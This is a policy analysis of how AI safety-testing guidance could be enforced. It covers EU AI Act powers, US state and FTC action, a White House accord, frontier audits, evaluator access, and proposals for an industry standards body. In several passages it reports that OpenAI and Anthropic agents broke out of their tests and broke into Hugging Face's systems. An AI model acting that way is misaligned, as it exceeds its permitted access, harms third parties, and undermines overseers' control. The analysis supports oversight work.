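The Commission has the strongest powers. Its AI Office would probably begin with a formal request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Such a request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, so a developer that invented a test would risk a fine. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

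The Commission could fine the developer as much for refusing access to the model as for skipping the test, which strengthens its position considerably. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May 2026, before these powers applied, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access. The British institute had already tested the model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is now building its own secure test environments.

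Whether a fine would change the developer's behaviour depends on its size and likelihood. Suppose that running the test would delay the release by four weeks, the EU code's suggested minimum for most evaluations, and cost the developer €200 million in sales. A company that cared only about money would run the test if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of a fine, *F* is its size and *G* is the gain from skipping the test. With the maximum fine of €1.2 billion, the chance would have to be above one in six. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, €120 million, skipping the test would pay even if the fine were certain. Losing the European market could cost much more, so the power to withdraw a model may deter developers better than the fines do.

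By early December 2026 the Commission had used only its power to ask questions. It sent its first binding requests in late August, asking developers of advanced models about security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken out of their tests, and received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying the Commission would open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

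OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the Commission will have taken at least five months to open formal proceedings. At that pace, a case about a February release would open in July, by which time the developer might already be selling a newer model.

Officials also have to notice the problem. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A missing evaluation should be easier to find, at least if the company signed the code, because it would leave a gap in the Model Report that signatories have to send to the AI Office.

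The case would be harder if the developer had run its own test but hired no outside evaluator. Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention outside experts, although Virkkunen described using them as an obligation under the Act for very capable models. The detailed requirement comes from the code. A company that had signed the code would struggle to explain the omission, but one that had not could argue that its own staff's evaluation was enough, and the courts would have to decide.

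### State attorneys general

California could act because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework, and this developer promised a cyberattack test in its framework. Without that promise, the attorney general would have to rely on the misleading system card. The law also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, so the developer must either disclose that it skipped the test or hide that it did.

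The penalty would be small, since the developer in the example earns $1 million in under a quarter of an hour. The state might count several violations, such as the missing test and the false statement about it, but even ten would cost far less than the four-week delay. New York's penalties are also too low to matter much by themselves, although a public case brought by a state could hurt a company more by damaging its reputation than by fining it.

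State officials have relied on broader powers so far. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of that month he subpoenaed the company for information about other cybersecurity incidents and risks. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office is also monitoring whether the AI industry complies with state law. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta filed his lawsuit in November under public nuisance and unfair competition laws.

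Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, applied for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (2026). Such an order would cost a developer far more than a state penalty, but a judge would want strong evidence before halting a company's main business.

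Both states acted after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. No authority appears to have penalised a frontier developer merely for leaving out an evaluation.

### The FTC and broken promises

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The developer's false statement about rigorous cyber testing could meet that definition, especially if businesses bought the model because of it. If the system card had not mentioned cyber testing, the FTC would have a weaker case and would probably have to argue that the release was unfair because it caused substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid.

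The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it obtains an order and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A developer that misdescribed its tests might face years of FTC supervision before any fine.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. In its 30 October summary, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expected the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. His approach is better suited to cases about false claims than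 to a general duty to test, since the FTC can enforce a promise without writing a testing standard.

### Customers and the press

A customer can act faster than a regulator if its contract requires an evaluation the developer skipped. A bank with such a clause could withhold payment, end the contract or claim damages, depending on the wording. An insurer could refuse to renew the developer's cover. But most customers cannot see a developer's internal test records, so they would probably learn from someone else that the evaluation was skipped.

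Journalists and outside evaluators have supplied much of this information. In August 2026 the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their account of the Hugging Face break-in, and an Anthropic researcher resigned soon afterwards with a public warning about AI. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Public pressure drew this promise within weeks, while the Commission was still collecting answers. But it is an unreliable way to enforce guidance, because it depends on a dramatic event and a missing test attracts little attention until something goes wrong.

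### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

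1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees the repairs.

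In the first layer, companies also promise to keep their models from breaking into other systems or using them in unintended ways, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The developer in the example would probably break this promise, because it cannot monitor a cyber ability it never measured. The third layer might not reveal the breach. The outsider assesses the company's controls, and a company with narrow controls could pass without anyone testing its model for hacking.

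The accord has no penalties and creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws later, but that the companies are committed to them anyway. That commitment might still have some legal effect, because the FTC could treat a company's advertising as deceptive if it falsely claimed to follow the accord. The FTC does not appear to have tested this argument.

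On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on dates, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance by that January date.

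The order of these dates is odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. An auditor hired early can point out weak standards, but it may also help write them and then judge its own work.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, raises a related objection in *Schellman CEO* (2026), arguing that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. One might give broad access to a firm it has no other business with, while the other might ask the consultants who designed its controls to examine a few of those controls. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so Desai would benefit from stricter rules on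 who may do this work, but the accord's text supports the objection. The accord also specifies no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could fill some of these gaps.

The accord has the advantage of committing six large companies to outside assessment at least a year before Illinois's audits begin, and its deadlines give journalists and legislators something specific to check in January. But a company could name an auditor without disclosing anything about the contract, and outsiders would then know only that it had met the deadline.

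### Auditing as enforcement

An auditor with enough access could find the missing cyberattack test before anyone outside the company suspected it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous third-party checking of developers' safety and security claims, and of their systems and practices, using non-public information. The auditor would give boards, regulators, customers and insurers reliable evidence to act on, but would not punish the company.

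The paper recommends measuring a company against its own safety and security policies, the regulations that apply to it and the industry's best practices. The company's own policies would be enough in the example, since it promised in its framework to run a test and never did. The regulations would add Article 55 of the AI Act. Best practice is the hardest to use. An auditor could show that the industry tests for cyber ability, but if the company had run a weak test, the auditor would have to decide how much elicitation was enough, and existing guidance doesn't specify that.

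To check these things, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and governance records, and to interview staff. The amount of access would depend on the level of assurance, meaning how confident readers can be in the conclusions. The paper proposes four levels:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
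|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Baseline for frontier AI now; matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risk across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
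| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, the auditor might accept the system card's account of cyber testing if the company backed it with a plausible summary. At AAL-2, the auditor could ask for the computing records of the test runs and interview the people who supposedly ran them, and would be much more likely to discover that no tests were run. But a determined company could still forge the records, so the paper reserves the strongest claim for AAL-4.

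Audits also go out of date, for example if a developer connects a model to new tools a month after an auditor approves it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. They recommend periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of faster changes.

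The proposal has an enforcement gap, because a developer that ignores guidance can also decline an audit. The paper suggests that governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and that insurance could create another incentive. These measures would work less well on a company that can do without both government contracts and insurance. Illinois takes a more direct approach and requires outside auditors by law. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate, insure or certify AI, so the paper is partly recommending more work for their field. That is no reason to reject the proposal, but it makes independent checks on audit quality more important.

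### Who pays the auditor?

In most industries, companies pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid upsetting them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from consulting for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then created a public board to inspect audit firms and restricted the consulting they could do for companies they audited.

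The conflict could be worse in frontier AI because evaluators have so few customers. An accounting firm that loses one client has hundreds of others, while an evaluator might depend on two or three developers. METR has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits from them. Philanthropy can support a few small non-profits this way, but probably not yearly audits of every large developer.

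Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period when people move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option would be a levy on large developers, with a separate body choosing and paying the auditor. The industry would still bear the cost, but a company could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding. This would need a law, because a developer that dislikes scrutiny has no reason to join voluntarily.

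### Access and the right to publish

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see, since a leaked model design could be worth billions to a competitor, but auditors may need the same information to judge a risk. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says this conflict has led to disputes and redactions. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

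Anthropic then announced more generous terms for METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the text.

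Other evaluators have fewer rights under Anthropic's three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
- In the third, which only METR has reached, they can see roughly what an employee sees and may publish on much the same terms as in the second.

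Anthropic has put SecureBio in the first tier, where it is checking what the company's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. The need for approval is hard to reconcile with AEF-1, the evaluators' own conditions, which do not let a developer remove an unfavourable finding. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

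The right to dispute a redaction is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing, but they still don't know whether the redacted passage contains a trade secret or an embarrassing result. A regulator with access to the full report could check. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

Anthropic still chose all these evaluators itself. OpenAI also chose the evaluators for its pilot, which embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research. METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

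### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees who will talk to them, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 matters beyond the company. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had campaigned for slower AI development.

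OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three researchers for raising safety concerns, and that an internal investigation found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter. The company also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

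*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI began a leak investigation after a news site published details of the design of its Astra model. The company suspected the three of passing information on model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. Security staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

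The researchers say they shared no confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, and that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to end her access to it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

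The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, though it may have legitimate privacy and security reasons. The researchers have given detailed accounts, but they can describe only what the company told them. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

The effect on other staff is a problem for auditing whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors, and its research leaders agreed with the letter's recommendations. But if employees cannot tell which conversations might get them fired, auditors will learn less from interviewing them, even when the contract promises full access.

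California law only partly protects employees who report safety problems. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for critical safety risks who report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. This list of recipients does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR about the missing cyberattack test could have less protection than one who told the attorney general. Legislators could add accredited auditors to the list. Developers could act sooner by publishing what staff may tell an auditor and through which channels, which is close to what Korbak has asked for.

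## Should a single body set the standards?

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. In November the company announced its terms and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four can study internal models, source code and training data. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

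Nobody has the authority to rule on whether OpenAI kept its promise. A single standards body could have that authority, but people who want one disagree about who should run it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan an industry body, while others want a public authority or state-licensed private verifiers. Some would rather have several bodies that check one another.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

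In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that the body would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under government supervision. He argued that industry would have to provide most of the funding so that the body could attract the best technical staff and pay for computing. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all favoured outside testing and a US-led body that could certify companies and limit access to dangerous models.

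The plan then lost its government role. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) said the industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator. But a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

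On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies would go ahead with a standards body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI had confirmed only that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). None of the three appears to have announced a launch by early December, so it is too early to describe SAFA as a working organisation. OpenAI's remark in November about missing standards also suggests that SAFA had not yet issued any on access for evaluators.

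*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest description of SAFA's tasks. SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. These are sensible choices, since existing guidance is weak on all of them. The working group has not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the federal testing centre. The group expects to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of assessments, though the standards could cover them later if their models are capable enough.

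The group had discussed leaders as different as the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. If Barnes became SAFA's scientific adviser, she would advise a body that accredits METR and its competitors. The field has so few experts that almost any appointment would create a similar conflict of interest.

### How FINRA and INPO make members comply

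FINRA's power comes from Congress. Nearly every American firm that deals in securities with the public must belong to it, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's main rules and can change them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

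Membership in FINRA's predecessor became compulsory only in 1983. Before then, Congress expressly allowed members to deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other, so a broker that stayed out lost money.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no such legal power. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors, some on loan from other utilities, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the utilities' chief executives, and the operators' mutual insurer takes them into account. Each utility also knows that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

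INPO also works alongside a public regulator that can close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had warned the owner about poor management, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then blamed the company's leadership, and the company's top two executives left the following year. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

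| Source of power | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Every US operator belongs | Rules undecided |
| Public regulator | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant | No government oversight |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Grades that rival executives see, and insurance costs | Not set out |
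| Competition between members | Strong, but the rules bind all of them | Weak, since most utilities served their own territory | Very strong |

Frontier AI shares some of the conditions INPO worked under. There are few companies, and they share a reputation to some extent. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, led to demands for regulation of the whole industry. But AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, so they have much more to lose than utilities did by showing each other their problems. Insurers have little influence on them, and no US regulator can order a developer to withdraw a model just for skipping a test.

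Europe is different because the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model there, so a SAFA member that sells in Europe faces a regulator somewhat like INPO's. But the Commission does not supervise SAFA and has no duty to act on its findings.

### A public authority

Anthropic is planning an industry body while also asking for a law that goes further. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the government should be able to block or deter deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei added a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies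 as a complete solution.

A public authority's rules would bind companies that refuse to join SAFA. The authority could also publish its findings, as federal car-safety officials do with crash tests. Its weakness is limited capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed framework in which CAISSI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If CAISSI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. The think tank concluded that such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISSI has the staff and tools to keep up. With CAISSI's present budget, the requirement would bind them little.

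The same review points out that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. This is a good reason not to assume that the private sector must do the work. But government testing depends on Congress paying for it, and five developers may together release dozens of models a year.

Without legal powers, even a well-funded institute depends on companies' goodwill. In September Anthropic chose not to give the British institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, a first for a major model, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Anthropic campaigns for compulsory testing, and if it can decline a voluntary test, other companies will too.

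A public authority may also be slow. Amodei, in an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Politicians can also interfere with it, as reports of CAISSI's informal line to the White House suggest. Some in Congress think even a better regulator would not be enough, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

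### Licensed private verifiers

A state can instead set the goals and let approved private firms check whether developers meet them. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and developers. In at least the early versions of the bill, certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Supporters expected expert verifiers to update their methods faster than legislators could amend a statute. This legal protection would have been only as good as the verifiers' tests, and verifiers might have attracted more customers by offering easier ones.

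AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. This would make bad auditors easier to identify, but developers could still choose among the rest. No verifier or auditor appears to have worked under either bill yet.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive.

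The original bill would have given developers one set of American rules on these subjects, whereas the new one would set a minimum that California or New York could exceed. Technology companies want a single set of rules, and the trade group CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate rests mainly on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. But Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further.

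According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not accepted the changes to the bill, and Trahan may go on without him. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes in December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. The full text of the new version is not yet public, so it is unclear who would approve the auditors.

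*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect an opt-in fee from the industry, and assign an auditor to each audit. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to direct testing by an agency partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president.

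A small calculation shows why assignment matters. Suppose that a model is a borderline case and that each of five accredited firms has a 30% chance of approving it. If the clearinghouse picks the firm, the chance of approval is 30%. If the developer can sound out all five and hire whichever seems willing, the chance that at least one will approve is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

This assumes that the firms judge independently. Real firms would probably agree more often, which would make the gap smaller, but the developer would still gain from choosing.

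The proposal's weak point is that it is opt-in. A developer that expects an unfavourable audit could stay outside the system unless a law or its customers required an audit. The clearinghouse would also need enough accredited firms, because assigning auditors neutrally achieves little if only two firms can do the work.

### Several bodies that check one another

Elon Musk has proposed that competing AI companies test each other's models before release. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a narrower arrangement, in which each could search the other's commercial models for vulnerabilities under a binding agreement not to keep the other's data. Rivals have the skills and a motive to find faults, but they may also have a motive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. Because the agreement covers models already on sale, it would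 not prevent the release of a dangerous model.

Public bodies can check each other too, as the joint tests by the American, British and Singaporean institutes showed. If three testers work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6%. If all three follow one body's instructions and those instructions recommend weak prompts, they may well miss it together, and the chance rises towards 40%. A single standard for elicitation could therefore make tests easier to compare but also make it more likely that every tester misses the same ability.

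The drawback of having several bodies is that they cannot settle a disagreement among themselves. A developer with one favourable and one unfavourable result will cite the favourable one. Several testers are more useful when another body decides what must happen if their findings conflict.

### Capture, small developers and antitrust

The objection that large companies would write rules to suit themselves comes from opposite political camps. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture". In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of the rules, but that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but asks why the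 industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and says the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has since signed an international pledge on common technical standards, which suggests that he does not object to standards themselves.

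The companies reply that their proposals would spare small firms. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that rules should avoid needless barriers for start-ups and should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Anthropic's proposed law would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only to developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). These limits answer much of Sacks's objection about cost, but they do not answer Gomez's objection, because a company below the threshold today may want to exceed it next year and would then have to follow rules that its larger rivals helped to write.

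Open-weight developers face a particular risk. If SAFA adopted the prudent-sounding rule that a developer must always be able to withdraw a model after release, no open-weight developer could comply, however harmless its model. Something similar happened in the American construction industry, when steel producers packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield that conduct from antitrust law.

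Interpretation can be abused in the same way. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of a company that made boiler safety devices also helped lead the committee that interpreted the engineering society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its answer implied that a rival's device was unsafe. The company's sales staff then used the answer against the rival. The Supreme Court held the society liable. SAFA would need to keep a company's staff away from rulings on its competitors, which would be hard if three competitors supply most of the experts.

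Antitrust law limits what SAFA could do without government support. Courts usually let competitors agree on how to measure safety, since buyers may benefit. An agreement to delay releases looks much more like a limit on output, which antitrust law treats severely. Refusing to deal with outsiders would be risky too. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange made its members cut their wire connections to a Texas broker without giving him a hearing, and the Supreme Court held that its power to regulate itself did not protect it from antitrust liability. If cloud companies agreed to refuse computing to developers outside SAFA, they could expect a similar lawsuit.

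Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver that would let frontier companies coordinate on safety standards. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a piece on a minor news site, reports that a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt companies that share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption to defence legislation. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that it could look like "moat digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse.

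How much of an antitrust exemption SAFA needs depends on its tasks. Since 2004 a federal statute has treated standards organisations more leniently under antitrust law if their process is open and balanced and allows appeals, but it does not protect the companies that take part. SAFA could probably write test methods and accredit auditors under that statute if it admitted Cohere, Meta and open-weight developers to the process. Only a coordinated slowdown would clearly need a broader exemption, and Congress could make that power subject to public supervision. Ferguson's suspicion is therefore a stronger reason to keep the exemption narrow and supervised than to refuse one.

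### How the four answers compare

| Test | Industry body | Public authority | Licensed verifiers | Several bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong, from members' staff | Depends on budget and pay | Good, but few firms | Divided between them |
| Independence | Weak, unless outsiders control it | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Better if someone else picks the verifier | Varies, though each can expose the others |
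| Speed | Fast while members agree | Slow, unless the law allows quick updates | Fast | Fast to publish, slow to agree |
| Reach beyond the US | Members' products worldwide | Foreign developers that sell in the US | As far as the law that licenses them | Potentially the widest |
| Settling interpretation | For members only | Yes, subject to the courts | No, verifiers can disagree | No |

In the earlier example, a developer's hacking test gave an inconclusive result. SAFA could announce within weeks that such a result counts as a failure, but Meta could ignore the announcement. A public authority could impose the same rule on all developers, but only after a longer process and perhaps a lawsuit. Two licensed verifiers might interpret the result differently, and so might regulators in Washington and Brussels.

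FINRA combines parts of these answers. The industry funds it and supplies expertise, and FINRA drafts its own rules, while the SEC approves them and can overturn FINRA's decisions. Hassabis's original proposal allowed for a supervisor like the SEC, but SAFA, as reported, does not. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a proposed rule, which would be slow for a test method that may last a year. An AI supervisor could instead approve the procedure for changing tests and let the industry body replace individual tests under it.

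No American body would cover every important model, since many developers of open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. If SAFA kept a dangerous ability out of its members' products, users might find it in a free model a few months later. The delay could still give defenders valuable time to fix software, but the standard alone would not prevent the harm.

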